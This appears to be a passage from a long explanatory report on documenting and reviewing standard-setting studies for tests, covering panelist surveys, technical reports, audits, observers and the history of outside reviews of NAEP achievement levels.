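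Rodeck and colleagues note that organisers usually search evaluation data only for negative comments. They used the linked answers to study how far each panelist's cut score moved between the first two rounds. Language group, confidence, comfort with the task, views on the time allowed, and the interactions between language and these ratings accounted for 40 per cent of the variation. With seven predictors and only 39 people, some of that fit is due to chance, and the usual statistical adjustment lowers the figure to about 26 per cent. Panelists who were less comfortable with the task moved more in the English-speaking group but less in the French-speaking group. This difference is hard to interpret, but it could not have been found with anonymous forms.

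### An average that hides the problem

Suppose fifteen panelists set a cut score for the nursing board's 40-item test and then fill in a survey under private codes. Fourteen call the process successful or very successful. Five say the description of the borderline nurse was unclear.

| | Ten who found the description clear | Five who found it unclear | All fifteen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the process successful | 9 | 5 | 14 |
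| Average rating of the description (out of 5) | 4.7 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| Individual cut scores | 25 to 28 | 31 to 35 | 25 to 35 |
| Average cut score | 27 | 33 | 29 |

The 3.8 is the average of ten ratings of 4 or 5 and five ratings of 2, so the survey would look reassuring if the board published only the right-hand column. Publishing every rating would help, but it would show only that a third of the panel found the description unclear.

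The codes show that these five people also set the five highest cut scores. If clarity were unrelated to strictness, the chance of this would be 1 in 3,003. Their ratings raise the panel's cut score from 27 to 29, so candidates with 27 or 28 marks fail.

This does not prove that the wording caused the high cut scores. The five may have pictured an average nurse because the description gave them nothing better, or they may have called the description unclear because they thought it too lenient. The board should interview them to find out. It should not drop their ratings unless a rule written before the meeting allows it, especially since the other ten have only said they understood the description.

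The one panelist who did not call the process successful was among those ten, so a reviewer who followed up only that complaint would have interviewed someone with an ordinary cut score.

### When to ask

If the board had asked about the description right after training, the facilitator could have clarified it and repeated the practice ratings before anyone rated the real test. When the problem emerges only in the final survey, the board can only report it or pay for another meeting. An early survey is useful only if somebody reads it before the first round. The board could decide in advance, for example, that the round will not start while more than two panelists rate the description below 4.

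WestEd's *Grade 12 Preparedness Research Project Judgmental Standard Setting (JSS) Studies* (2011) describes a more thorough schedule. WestEd, a research organisation, ran panels for NAEP's governing board to find the scores that show a pupil is ready for college or job training. It gave panelists five questionnaires during each session, partly to check whether staff needed to intervene.

Questions asked at the end of a study also rely on memory. Rodeck and colleagues waited until then to ask panelists how confident they had been in each of the three rounds. On a four-point scale, average confidence rose from 2.75 in the first round to 3.65 in the third among English-speaking panelists, and from 2.74 to 3.74 among French-speaking panelists. The average cut scores hardly changed. The researchers acknowledge that panelists may not have remembered the earlier rounds well, and people who finish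 a task feeling confident may exaggerate how unsure they were at the start.

Some questions do have to wait, because panelists cannot say whether they accept a cut score until they have seen it.

### Results from real panels

Panelists usually answer favourably, but some have expressed doubts in published surveys. In 1992 the testing company ACT surveyed the panels that set NAEP's achievement levels in mathematics and reading. The National Academies' *Setting Achievement Levels* (2017), part of an outside evaluation of those levels, reprints the results.

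| Answer | Mathematics | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Would definitely sign a statement recommending the levels | 56% | 65% |
| Would probably sign | 43% | 28% |
| Would probably not sign | 1% | 7% |
| Felt coerced to change ratings in round 2, at least to some extent | 18% | 35% |
| Felt coerced in round 3, at least to some extent | 19% | 22% |
| Thought the levels would be defensible only to some extent, or less | 13% | 15% |

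ACT concluded that panelists generally, though not unanimously, reported that the process had worked. The National Academies agree that the evaluations were largely positive, but stress that 35 to 44 per cent of panelists were not definitely willing to sign. Both accounts are accurate. An answer of "probably" expresses a mild reservation, and no panelist said they would definitely refuse.

The answers about coercion are more troubling because, according to the meeting documentation, nobody tried to coerce panelists into changing their ratings. On a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("to a great extent"), the reading panelists' average for round 2 was only 2.0, but a third of them felt some pressure. They may have meant pressure from a facilitator, from colleagues or from the data. ACT's question did not distinguish between these, although each would need a different remedy.

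WestEd asked its panelists more bluntly whether they would change their panel's cut score if they could. Between 70 and 90 per cent said no in the four panels on training for computer support, and between 56 and 100 per cent said no in the four on heating, ventilation and air conditioning. WestEd correctly concluded that most panelists were satisfied. But if only 56 per cent of a panel would keep its cut score, the adopting body should want to know whether the others would raise or lower it.

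WestEd's study also shows that panelists' confidence is a poor guide to whether another panel would agree with them. Two ten-member panels separately set a mathematics cut score for computer support training. Their average confidence was 3.8 and 4.6 out of 5, they rated their understanding of the task at 4.4 and 4.7, and neither reported much pressure from colleagues. One panel set the cut score at 165 on NAEP's 300-point scale, which about 38 per cent of pupils would reach, and the other set it at 185, which about 19 per cent would reach.

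Panelists answered WestEd's more specific questions less favorably. The panels used the bookmark method, in which panelists place a single marker in a list of items ordered by difficulty. When asked whether that order matched their own sense of difficulty, the computer support panels averaged between 3.3 and 4.0 out of 5, and the heating panels between 3.1 and 3.6. These answers are more useful than the general ones because panelists who disagree with the order may struggle to place the marker.

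Pitoniak's accountants preferred the method that gave less consistent cut scores. Besides rating profiles, they used a consensus method, in which they discussed groups of items and agreed on a cut score. Thirteen of fifteen respondents thought the consensus method had definitely or probably put the cut score in the right place. Only seven of sixteen thought the same of the profile method, while eight were unsure and one said "probably no". Yet two panels using the consensus method on different forms of the test set cut scores of 67 and 74 per cent of the items. The two cut scores from the profile method differed by no more than three percentage points.

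The accountants may still have had a point. Pitoniak estimated that 27 to 35 per cent of candidates would pass under the consensus method and about half under the profile method. The examination's usual pass rate was 24 to 28 per cent.

### Why praise is weaker evidence than criticism

Panelists may praise a meeting for reasons that have little to do with its quality. Many are reluctant to criticise staff who have looked after them for several days, and the National Academies warn that people who have worked together on such an exercise "become invested in the process and its results". Hambleton writes that panelists like discussing their ratings very much, "or at least they report that they do".

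A survey is even less likely to catch a misunderstanding that panelists have not noticed. In one of Pitoniak's panels, some accountants believed that candidates should get about 75 per cent of the items right, apparently because they thought this was official policy. The facilitators discovered this belief only late in the session, and the panel's cut score came out at 74 per cent. Seven of the eight panelists later said that the cut score was probably in the right place. *Evaluating Panelists’ Understanding of Standard Setting Data* (Baron, Sireci and Slater, 2020) reports a survey of eight panels of teachers, in which many understood the data they saw but others did not. Some read more into the statistics on the panel's judgments than those figures represent.

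Since these influences mostly push ratings up, low ratings are still informative. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that panelists rate 200 studies, half sound and half flawed, and praise 95 of the sound ones and 80 of the flawed ones. Of the 175 studies they praise, 54 per cent are sound, little better than the 50 per cent in the full set. Of the 25 they criticize, 20 are flawed. A survey can therefore be worth running because criticism helps identify flawed studies, even if praise does little to confirm quality.

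When panelists give high ratings to their understanding of the feedback, those ratings are easier to believe if the panelists also answer knowledge questions correctly, like those in the readiness check after training. Baron and colleagues call for more training and for evaluating how well panelists understand the data. The nursing board could describe a panelist whose cut score is 33 on a panel with a median of 29, and ask what the comparison shows. The correct answer is that at least half the panel set a cut score of 29 or lower, which does not mean that 33 is wrong.

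An interviewer can also ask a panelist to rate an item aloud and explain the number. Someone other than the facilitator should conduct the interviews and include both the strictest and the most lenient panelists. Holding some interviews a few weeks later would allow time for the commitment panelists built up at the meeting to fade.

An outside observer can check panelists' accounts against what happened. Hambleton suggests having a "formative evaluator" catalogue the strengths and weaknesses of the training and the rest of the study. If panelists report a free discussion but the observer's notes show that two people did most of the talking, the agency should investigate before relying on the survey.

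Comparing panels also helps, because panelists usually answer favourably. One computer support panel averaged 3.8 for confidence, which WestEd describes as at least "somewhat confident". But the other seven panels on computer support and heating all averaged 4.3 or more. The less confident panel had also lowered its cut score from 172 to 165 after seeing the impact data, and WestEd could not readily explain why. Interviews with its ten members might have revealed the reason.

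## The technical report, the adopting body and outside observers

Surveys and rating sheets can help outsiders only if the agency keeps them and lets somebody read them. The technical report brings these records together. Hambleton's rule of thumb is that a description of the method should let someone else replicate the study, and this is a good test for the whole report. Another team should be able to recruit a similar panel, run the same meeting and do the same calculation, even if it arrives at a different cut score.

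A report on a yes/no Angoff study is little use to a second team if it leaves out the definition of "yes". Suppose a panelist thinks that borderline nurses have a 90 per cent chance of answering ten of the 40 items correctly, a 60 per cent chance on another fifteen and a 30 per cent chance on the remaining fifteen. If "yes" means at least an even chance, the panelist says yes to 25 items. If it means at least a two-thirds chance, the panelist says yes to only ten. The panelist's cut score falls by 15 marks, although their view of the nurses hasn't changed.

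### What the record should contain

The fullest checklist comes from Perie (2008), in *TAC Requirements for Standard Setting Plans and Reports Submitted for K–12 Assessments*. Perie wrote it for Pennsylvania with input from members of the state's technical advisory committee (TAC), a group of measurement experts who advise a state on its tests. It covers a plan, which the committee reviews before the panel meets, and a report, which it reviews afterwards. The table combines the checklist's main requirements with records discussed in earlier sections.

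| Record | Details that are easy to leave out |
|---|---|
| Plan, with dated changes | The smallest acceptable panel and the exact wording of each task |
| Panel selection file | Target numbers beside actual ones, with reasons for any gap |
| Agenda and training materials | How facilitators decided that panelists were ready |
| Performance descriptions | The borderline descriptions that the panelists wrote themselves |
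| Ratings from every round | The spread as well as the average, and separate results for each table |
| Feedback | Impact data as the panelists saw them |
| Calculation | Any conversion from marks to another scale |
| Survey results | How many people chose each answer, and every written comment |
| Departures from the plan | Who approved each change, and when |
| Validity evidence | Comparisons with other tests, as well as agreement within the panel |

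Perie suggests writing the report by copying whole sections of the plan and changing the future tense to the past. This saves work, but it can make the report false if the meeting departed from the plan. "Panelists will discuss their ratings for an hour" becomes "panelists discussed their ratings for an hour", even if they stopped after twenty minutes. To prevent this, Perie requires the section on procedures to describe what happened rather than what the organisers intended.

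The executive summary also needs care, because policymakers often read nothing else. Perie would include the spread of the panelists' judgments with the cut scores and impact data. A board that sees only a cut score of 29 cannot know whether the panelists' own cut scores ran from 28 to 30 or from 20 to 38.

Zieky and Perie advise agencies to document a study as though someone will have to reconstruct and defend every part of it long after the participants have forgotten the details. They recommend keeping the judges' ratings from every stage and a record of the qualifications of the people who ran the study.

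### A recent report checked against the list

In July 2025, the Illinois State Board of Education (ISBE) held a five-day meeting in Springfield to set new cut scores for its school tests. Nineteen committees covered the English, mathematics and science tests, including the ACT, a college admission test that Illinois gives in grade 11. ISBE's *Standard Setting Report* (2025) is long and discloses an unusual amount about the preparations.

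| Record | What the report contains | What is missing or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | An account of its drafting, review and trial | The plan is not among the appendices |
| Panel selection | Selection criteria, number of applicants, panelists' backgrounds | No target shares for each group, no count of people who declined |
| Agenda and training | Agendas, presentations and the readiness quiz | – |
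| Descriptions | A link to the published descriptions | No appendix of the panels' borderline descriptions |
| Ratings | Results by round, with samples of individual judgments | No appendix of complete item ratings |
| Feedback | Examples of the charts and tables, and the ACT data books | – |
| Calculation | Use of medians, a definition of "yes", conversion to the reporting scale | – |
| Survey | A section on panelists' feedback, and appendices on the surveys | – |
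| Departures from the plan | – | No separate section |
| Validity evidence | Agreement among panelists, data on college success for the ACT | No separate section weighing the evidence |

The method is well described. ISBE defined a "yes" as at least a 50 per cent chance of success, which removes the ambiguity in the nursing example. The account of the trial is also useful because it shows why ISBE chose the method and that it did so three months before the panels met. After the state's technical advisory committee raised questions about clarity and efficiency, staff acted as panelists in April and tried two methods on the grade 3 tests. The methods gave broadly similar impact data, and the staff preferred yes/no Angoff. Five days later, the organisers took the results to members of the committee.

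The panel figures are less consistent. ISBE reports selecting 155 panelists from more than 900 applicants, but also reports that 147 people filled 254 committee places. The places in its table of committees add up to 231. ISBE counts more than 45 counties in one passage and 35 in another. Dropouts or the later combined meetings may explain some of these differences, and none of them shows that a cut score is wrong. But a team that wanted to replicate the panel would have to ask which figures to use.

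The report includes a change log, a practice many agencies could copy. The log lists a first draft on 28 August 2025, a conversion table added in September, and revisions in October and November after comments from ISBE. The state board had approved the cut scores on 13 August, 15 days before the first draft, so its members must have relied on other material. This order may be common, since Perie's list of key dates also puts preparing cut scores for board approval before the draft report. However, Hambleton describes technical documentation as valuable information for the body that sets the standards. If the full report cannot be ready in time, the board should at least receive the results of every round, the survey answers and a list of departures from the plan.

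### From the panel's figure to the official one

A panel's cut score does not yet apply to anyone when the panel finishes its work, though many accounts of standard setting end there. Zieky and Perie call the panel's figure a provisional cut score and the one used to classify examinees an operational cut score. Policymakers with the authority to set the operational cut score may adopt the provisional one as it is or change it first.

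There can be several steps between a panel's recommendation and the adopted cut score. In Virginia, according to the Virginia Department of Education, the state superintendent reviews the committees' proposals for alignment across grades and subjects, and the state board then reviews and approves the final recommendations. One panel can also serve several adopting bodies. ETS convenes educators from a number of states to recommend a passing score for a licensing test, and each state's responsible agency then sets its own. Candidates with the same score could therefore pass in one state and fail in another.

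According to Zieky and Perie, legitimate reasons to adjust a cut score include giving examinees the benefit of the doubt and making pass rates more consistent across grades. Hambleton adds that boards often know more than the panel about the consequences of the cut score, but that changing it invites questions about the basis for the change.

A board can answer those questions if the record keeps each figure separate. Suppose the nursing panel recommends 29 out of 40:

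| Date | Cut score | Decided by | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 April | 29 | Panel, final round | Calculated by the rule fixed on 2 March |
| 4 May | 28 (proposed) | Board's director | Hospitals are short of nurses |
| 11 May | 30 | Board, by six votes to three | Passing an unsafe nurse is worse than failing a safe one |

A report that gave only the cut score of 30 and described it as "based on the recommendations of an expert panel" would be misleading, because no panel recommended 30. The table also records the rejected proposal of 28. A candidate who fails with 29 marks can see that the panel would have passed them and that the board must defend the difference.

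At a standard-setting meeting in Montana in July 2025, panelists rather than a board adjusted the cut scores. Six groups of educators first set cut scores for the state's English and mathematics tests in grades 3 to 8. *Montana July 2025 MAST Standard Setting* (Lorié, 2025) describes how representatives of the groups then compared results across grades. One participant thought that some grades had too many pupils in the lowest and highest categories. Another preferred to "err on the side of the kid", and a colleague replied that this would deny some pupils extra help. The representatives eventually made two adjustments to make the share of pupils in the lowest category more consistent across grades.

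These adjustments rested partly on how many pupils would fall into each category, so a reader should be able to distinguish them from the groups' own judgments. Montana's organisers handled this well by having the grade 7 and 8 mathematics group vote, before the comparison, on how far each of its cut scores could move. For one cut score, set by the bookmark method, seven of the group's eight members accepted a move of up to four pages down the booklet of items. The organisers later invited the representatives to justify any final placement outside the range their group had recommended. An adopting body could likewise ask the panel for an acceptable range as well as a single figure, and explain any decision to go outside that range.

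### Documentation and audit

A technical report is the agency's own account of what it did, and an audit is an independent check of that account against the underlying evidence. An auditor of the nursing board's study would recalculate the 29 from the item ratings, compare the saved first-round ratings with the published ones, and ask some panelists whether the discussion went as described. A thorough report makes an audit easier but cannot replace it, because the organisers may have left out an error or never noticed it.

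In 2025, an Oklahoma state office hired two organisations, ACS Ventures and WestEd, to evaluate cut scores set the year before. According to Davis-Becker, Buckendahl and colleagues' *Oklahoma 2024 Standard Setting Evaluation Report*, the evaluators had the published technical report. They also asked for the plan, each panelist's results by round, the observers' reports and the advisory committee's comments, but received none of them. Advisers, observers and the contractor's staff said they could not give interviews unless their nondisclosure agreements were waived. The evaluators therefore had to treat gaps in the technical report as gaps in the study.

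They could still reach some conclusions. The process generally looked acceptable, and panelists had said they were comfortable with it. But state law makes the Commission for Educational Quality and Accountability responsible for determining the cut scores, and the organisers had involved it only when they presented the final results for approval. The organisers also left out the comparisons in the technical report, such as the share of pupils who would have been proficient under the old cut scores. In English, a smaller share of pupils in every grade would have been proficient under the old cut scores than under the new ones.

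The omission mattered because Oklahoma had set its previous cut scores, in 2017, to bring its results closer to those of NAEP. In 2024, the proportion of pupils rated proficient in English across grades 4 and 8 was on average 22 percentage points higher on the state's tests than on NAEP. The average gap for Oklahoma and its neighbours was 15 points. The evaluators found no decision by the body responsible for the policy to abandon the 2017 aim, which is a problem whether or not the new cut scores were too low.

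The commission could have raised this before the panels met if it had seen the plan. Davis-Becker and colleagues recommend that the commission help design future studies, observe them and review any departures from the design, in addition to approving the results. Observing the studies conflicts with Morgan's advice to keep the adopting body out of the room because its presence may inhibit panelists. A commission could reduce the conflict by approving the plan in advance and sending one observer who does not speak to the panelists about their ratings.

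### Watching while it happens

An observer can record things that rating sheets and surveys miss. Lorié, whom Montana's education office had hired to observe, noticed that the grade 5 and 6 mathematics panelists did not talk to one another between their first two rounds. Their judgments hardly changed, and the organisers added a third round for the group. A report listing "three rounds" would not show that the second had gone wrong.

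The organisers also realised that the English groups were giving too much weight to the writing items, which were difficult but counted for only about 8 per cent of the score. The next morning, their senior psychometrician told the panelists that the organisers had explained this poorly, and all the English groups did a third round. According to the organisers, the correction affected the cut score for the highest category, which very few pupils would otherwise have reached. A reader can use Lorié's notes to judge whether the extra round corrected a misunderstanding or pushed the panel towards more convenient results. The organisers had already seen the impact data, so both are possible.

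Lorié concluded that the process gave a solid foundation for defensible cut scores. But Lorié could not watch all six rooms at once, so the notes cover only the conversations Lorié heard. An agency can improve coverage by putting an observer in every room, although too many observers may intimidate panelists. ISBE allowed no more than three per room and told them not to interfere. Most were agency or contractor staff, who could spot problems but were not independent.

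Independence is hard to achieve in a small field. Lorié was also the independent observer in Illinois and a member of that state's technical advisory committee. Three of the Oklahoma evaluators appear on the Illinois staff list as employees of the firm that supplied facilitators. None of this suggests bias, and few other people have the necessary expertise. An agency should still publish who paid each reviewer and what other work they do for the organisers.

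Technical advisory committees can catch faults earlier than observers because they see the plan, but they only advise. Oklahoma's committee told the state that minor curriculum changes might not require new cut scores, and suggested carrying over or checking the old ones. The state went ahead with setting new ones, and the evaluators could not find out why. An agency that rejects its committee's advice should record its reasons, as it would for an adjusted cut score.

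The US Department of Education has also long required states to submit evidence about their school tests, including how they set the cut scores, for review by outside experts. These peer reviewers work mainly from documents after the cut scores have been set. They can ask for missing evidence, but they cannot recover a discussion that nobody recorded. The review does not cover licensing boards or private companies.

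### Peer review during the study

Seismologists who advise on nuclear plants have gone further. They have too little data to calculate earthquake risk without expert judgment, and two major studies of nuclear sites in the central and eastern United States in the 1980s gave significantly different results. In the mid-1990s, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the Department of Energy and an electricity industry institute sponsored the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to recommend a better way of using experts. The resulting procedure is named after the committee.

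The NRC's current guidance, *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018), describes four levels of study, which increase in complexity and cost. In the main type of large study, Level 3, the team holds a first workshop on the important issues and available data, a second on competing models, and a third for feedback on its draft model. It makes preliminary calculations and tests which assumptions affect them most before it calculates the final result.

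A participatory peer review panel follows this work from stage to stage and comments during the study, instead of receiving a finished report. The panel is briefed after the preliminary calculations and before the final ones, when the team can still correct mistakes. The guidelines separate the reviewers' role from those of the experts who argue for particular models, the team that weighs the arguments, and the sponsor who pays.

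However, reviewers who help to shape a study may become reluctant to criticise it. They may also influence the cut score, for example by asking the facilitator to revisit only the high ratings. The board could require written comments on the procedure, bar comments on where the cut score should fall, and publish the comments with its replies. It could then ask one reader who took no part in the study to review the final report. A full SSHAC-style panel would be excessive for a classroom test, but it is sensible to match the amount of review to what depends on the result, as the NRC's system of levels suggests.

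### Records that cannot be published

Some of the evidence has to stay private, because future examinees could memorise the answers if an agency published the items its panelists rated. Perie accepts a report without the items, as long as it shows the range of difficulty panelists saw. For the bookmark method, Perie also wants the item map, which lists each item's position and properties without its text.

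Organizations differ in whether they name panelists. In at least one report on a licensing test, ETS lists the panelists' names and affiliations in an appendix, so readers can check their qualifications. ISBE instead publishes statistics on its panelists' region, experience and ethnicity. Named panelists can still rate honestly if the agency publishes their ratings only under codes, although codes give less protection on a small panel.

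Confidentiality rules can also destroy evidence. ISBE collected and shredded all panelists' notes with information about specific items. This protected the test, but the notes may have been the only record of why a panelist changed a rating. Keeping them in a locked archive for a fixed period would protect the items just as well.

A reviewer can examine secure material under the same kind of agreement that panelists sign. The agency could provide the items, the complete coded ratings and any recordings in a supervised room or on a restricted computer, and let the reviewer publish conclusions but not the items. The nondisclosure agreements should contain an exception for authorised reviewers, so that nobody has to seek a waiver later, as in Oklahoma.

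The public report should list each withheld document, the reason for withholding it, and who holds it. The Florida Department of Education's *Florida B.E.S.T. 2022–2023 Technical Report* partly does this. Its appendix list includes the security plan, the nondisclosure agreement, the readiness forms and the results of the rounds. It also lists separate forms for the educators' panel and for a second "reactor" panel, so an auditor can see which records to request for each.

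## The US national assessment: a documented procedure under outside review

Between 1991 and 2017, at least six groups of outside reviewers evaluated NAEP's cut scores. Few other cut scores have had so much scrutiny. The reviewers could be specific because the organisers had recorded so much of their work.

Congress created the National Assessment Governing Board in 1988 and told it to identify "appropriate achievement goals" for each grade and subject. In May 1990 the Board defined three achievement levels. Basic means partial mastery of the skills that proficient work requires, Proficient means solid academic performance, and Advanced means superior performance. Each level needs a separate cut score for each of grades 4, 8 and 12, so every subject has nine.

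### The first attempt, in 1990

In the summer of 1990, the Board brought 63 teachers, mathematics educators, business leaders and public officials to Vermont for two days. *NAEP Panel Sets Three Standards For ’90 Math Test* (Rothman, 1991) reports that they judged each question on a mathematics test that pupils had already taken. The Board had chosen the Angoff method on expert advice, because researchers had studied it more than the alternatives. But the panelists had no description of, for example, what a Proficient fourth-grader can do with fractions. *A History of NAEP Achievement Levels* (Bourque, 2009) explains that they had to turn the Board's general definitions directly into cut scores.

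The panel did not finish its work in two days, and the Board had to recall it for a second meeting. That meeting was held over two days in Washington, during a Jewish holiday, and only about half the panelists came, so the group that finished the work was not the full panel the Board had selected. A smaller group wrote the descriptions of the levels after the panelists had given their ratings.

Three expert panels warned that the process was flawed. Critics objected that the panelists' judgments differed too much and that the levels were inconsistent across grades. The Board responded by repeating the study with 211 people, more than 70 per cent of them classroom teachers, at meetings in California, Connecticut, Florida and Michigan. In May 1991 it adopted the cut scores from these meetings.

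Hambleton, who had advised the Board, considered the new levels technically defensible, although he thought the large share of teachers might have skewed them. Richard Jaeger, one of three evaluators the Board had hired, still found the spread of judgments unacceptably wide and the evidence of validity insufficient. He told the Board that it had dealt with the procedural issues, but that "procedural issues are not all this is about". Francie Alexander, a California education official, replied that some variability was to be expected and that the teachers had liked not having to reach a consensus.

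### The evaluators the Board dismissed

Jaeger's fellow evaluators were Daniel Stufflebeam and Michael Scriven. In their draft final report, in the summer of 1991, they wrote that despite many positive aspects the process was "insufficiently tested and validated, politically dominated, and of questionable credibility". They advised against using the levels to judge the quality of pupils' mathematics in 1990 or as a baseline for later years.

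*NAEP Board Fires Researchers Critical of Standards Process* (Rothman, 1991) reports that the Board fired the evaluators, called their draft too flawed to salvage, and wrote a 22-page rejoinder complaining of inaccuracies and a lack of data. Jaeger said the Board was trying "to kill the messenger", while Roy Truby, the Board's executive director, said the evaluators had never believed in achievement levels.

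Even if Truby was right about the evaluators' views, the spread of the ratings was on record for anyone to check. The Board made both the draft and its rejoinder available, but it had paid the team about $18,000 and could end the work when it disliked the conclusions. A congressional committee then asked the General Accounting Office (GAO) to judge which side was right. GAO audited federal programmes for Congress, and the Board could not dismiss it.

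The Board accepted one criticism from this period. Its 1990 definition of Advanced included the prediction that twelfth-graders at that level would be ready for rigorous college courses. Stufflebeam's team and *The validity and credibility of the achievement levels* (Linn, Koretz and colleagues, 1991) both concluded that NAEP data could not support such predictions, since NAEP tests pupils once and does not follow them to college. The criticism concerned the stated meaning of the levels, and the Board removed the predictions in 1993.

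### How the procedure changed

For the 1992 mathematics test, the Board hired the testing company ACT to run the study. Education Week's *NAEP Board Mulls New Standards for Math Performance* (1992) reports that 68 people, half of them classroom teachers, met for four days in St. Louis and agreed on definitions of the levels before judging any items.

ACT refined the procedure over the following years. One coordinator trained the panelists from all three grades together, and trained facilitators then worked with each grade. Panelists spent nearly two days of a five-day meeting on the test, its framework (which sets out what the test should cover) and the levels before they began rating. They received feedback in stages and answered questionnaires throughout.

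Work on the descriptions also moved to an earlier stage. In 1992 the panelists wrote them at the meeting. For the 1994 tests, the committees that wrote the frameworks also drafted the descriptions, and the panelists revised the drafts. From 1998, separate content panels finished the descriptions and the Board approved them before the rating panel met.

### GAO's verdict

Before the new procedure had produced any results, GAO wrote in an interim report that too much was uncertain to justify organising the 1992 results around the levels, according to *Education Week* (1992). GAO's *Educational Achievement Standards* (1993) called the 1990 approach procedurally flawed and the Board's interpretations of the scores doubtful. The Board had altered a well-known method in untested ways, and its panelists had worked without standards agreed by consensus.

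GAO also objected that the Board wanted each level to represent mastery of particular material, while a NAEP score measures overall performance. A longer meeting could not fix this. Two pupils may reach the same score, one through strong arithmetic and the other through strong geometry, so the score cannot show that either has mastered the geometry in the level's description. GAO concluded that the scale could express standards for overall performance but was a poor measure of specific knowledge.

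Sugrue, Novak and colleagues (1995), in *Mapping test items to the 1992 NAEP mathematics achievement level descriptions*, reached a related conclusion, warning readers not to assume that pupils at a given level could do what its description said they should. Both criticisms concern the meaning of the levels rather than the panel's conduct.

GAO acknowledged that the Board had substantially improved its procedures in 1992, but still judged the approach unsuitable for NAEP because the validity of the interpretations remained unresolved. The Board adopted some of GAO's recommendations. It ran pilot tests in 1992 and 1994 and set up a formal review of its policies by the government's education statisticians, but it refused to stop using the levels as the main way of reporting results. GAO's list marks every recommendation "Closed – Implemented", including that one, although GAO commented beside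 it that the Board had not followed it, so the status alone does not show whether a recommendation was followed.

### Six criticisms from the National Academy of Education

The National Academy of Education's *Setting Performance Standards For Student Achievement* (1993), by Lorrie Shepard and colleagues, evaluated the 1992 levels in mathematics and reading. The table classifies six of its criticisms, as listed in the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Achievement Levels for Mathematics and Reading* (2017).

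| Criticism | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| In reading, panelists relied more on personal experience and opinion than on the framework | Judgments |
| The organisers did not secure agreement on final descriptions before the panel set cut scores | Procedure |
| The cut scores contained large internal inconsistencies | Judgments |
| The Angoff method requires judgments that are virtually impossible to make | Judgments |
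| The process did not help panelists reach a consensus | Procedure |
| Adjusting the mathematics cut scores by one standard error implied a precision they did not have | Resulting levels |

The panelists' ratings were inconsistent in that they implied different cut scores for different kinds of item. Suppose the multiple-choice items imply a cut score of 240 and the written answers 270, and staff weight each type by its share of the test. If the shares are equal, the cut score is 255. If written answers make up a quarter of the test, it is 247.5, even though no panelist has changed their mind about what pupils should know. The researchers argued that the judges "could not maintain a consistent view" of a borderline pupil (quoted in Education Week, 1993).

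The criticism about consensus is harder to accept as it stands. Alexander had praised the 1991 meetings because teachers could disagree and still have their votes count. An agency can aim for agreement or for independent judgments, but a procedure that encourages one will usually reduce the other.

The Academy also compared the levels with outside evidence, such as the courses pupils took and their results on other examinations. It concluded that the Proficient and Advanced cut scores were consistently too high, and its evaluators recommended against using the levels to report the 1992 results. The Board kept using them, but in 1994 Congress gave them "developmental" status until an evaluation found them reasonable, valid and informative to the public.

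### The science levels of 1996

ACT used the same general method for the 1996 science test. Very few pupils in any grade reached Proficient, and almost none reached Advanced. The grade 8 panelists said they were not confident that they all understood the levels in the same way, and they were the first NAEP panel to express dissatisfaction with its results. ACT reconvened them, and they lowered their cut scores. At both meetings the public members were stricter than the educators, although the two groups had barely differed in earlier subjects.

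In February 1997 a Board committee compared the results with an international science test, NAEP results in other subjects, and Advanced Placement (AP) examinations, which test college-level work in high school. It then reset most of the nine cut scores, but the exact number is unclear. *Grading the Nation's Report Card* (National Research Council, 1999) gives the number as seven, but also counts four raised, five lowered and two unchanged, a total of eleven. In a single grade, as many as 40 of about 190 items moved to a different level.

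The Board needed new descriptions to match the new cut scores. In April, a group of science educators who had worked on the test declined to write them because the items at the new cut scores did not fit the Board's definitions of Basic, Proficient and Advanced. In June, a second group agreed to examine the items and describe what pupils at each level could do. The Board published the results in October as *What Do Students Know?* In earlier subjects, it had described what pupils should know before counting how many did, but in science it chose cut scores that gave reasonable percentages and then had educators describe the pupils in each group.

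The committee argued that Congress had asked for useful levels and that the Board's were more useful than the panel's. The Board also had the authority to overrule its panel, but it explained only that some recommendations "did not meet its criterion of reasonableness", without saying what the criterion was. The Council could follow the panel's work in detail but not the Board's changes to it. The Board could have avoided this procedural failure by recording each change with a reason, as in the nursing board's table of dates and decisions.

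### The 1999 verdict and its critics

The Council concluded that the process was "fundamentally flawed" and recommended replacing it. It gave three reasons: the results were not believable, the cut scores depended on the type and difficulty of the items, and panelists could not estimate probabilities accurately. The first reason concerns the resulting levels, and the other two concern the panelists' judgments.

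Hambleton, Robert Brennan, Rebecca Zwick and other measurement specialists published a response to the Council's chapter in 2000. The Council had listed four earlier sets of counterarguments from defenders of the levels in one sentence, without explaining any of them. Each of its three grounds for criticizing the levels can be challenged, partly with evidence from the chapter itself.

The Council thought the results unbelievable mainly because so few pupils reached Advanced compared with, for example, the number who did well in AP courses. Yet it also warned that the share of pupils at NAEP's Advanced level bears no relation to the share who succeed in AP courses. It also accepted that "true" levels do not exist, and if so, a low percentage is not in itself an error. The comparison is fairer for the 1992 levels, because the Board's definition of Advanced then mentioned AP tests as a possible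 reference, while the 1993 definition, used for the science test, did not. However, the Board also rejected the science results, and anyone defending them has to explain why.

On the second criticism, panelists may reasonably expect more of pupils in written answers than in multiple-choice items, because the two test different skills. The organisers may also have caused part of the gap in cut scores between the two formats by using different rating methods, which often yield different results. In 1992 panelists rated extended written answers by picking out samples of pupils' work typical of borderline performance. Neither of these explains the similar gap between easy and difficult items, so this criticism is harder to answer than the first.

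The Council's third ground matters most at the Advanced level, where pupils get most items right. Suppose a borderline Advanced pupil has a 95 per cent chance of answering each of 100 items correctly. The pupil's expected score is 95, but panelists who round their estimates up to 100 per cent would set the cut score at 100. Unlike random errors, such rounding always raises the cut score.

Mark Reckase, who helped run the studies, answered in 2001 that people do complex tasks every day and that complexity affects only how much training and background they need. The panelists had experience with pupils and extensive training, and they were confident that they had done the task well. Edward Haertel, another measurement specialist, argued that same year that experience could not be enough, because no real pupil has exactly the skills in the written description of the borderline pupil.

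The panelists' confidence is weak support for Reckase's view, but Haertel's objection would apply to nearly every use of the Angoff method, including in the many licensing examinations that still rely on it. Experiments can measure the errors by comparing estimates with the results of real pupils near the cut score, but someone still has to decide how much error is acceptable.

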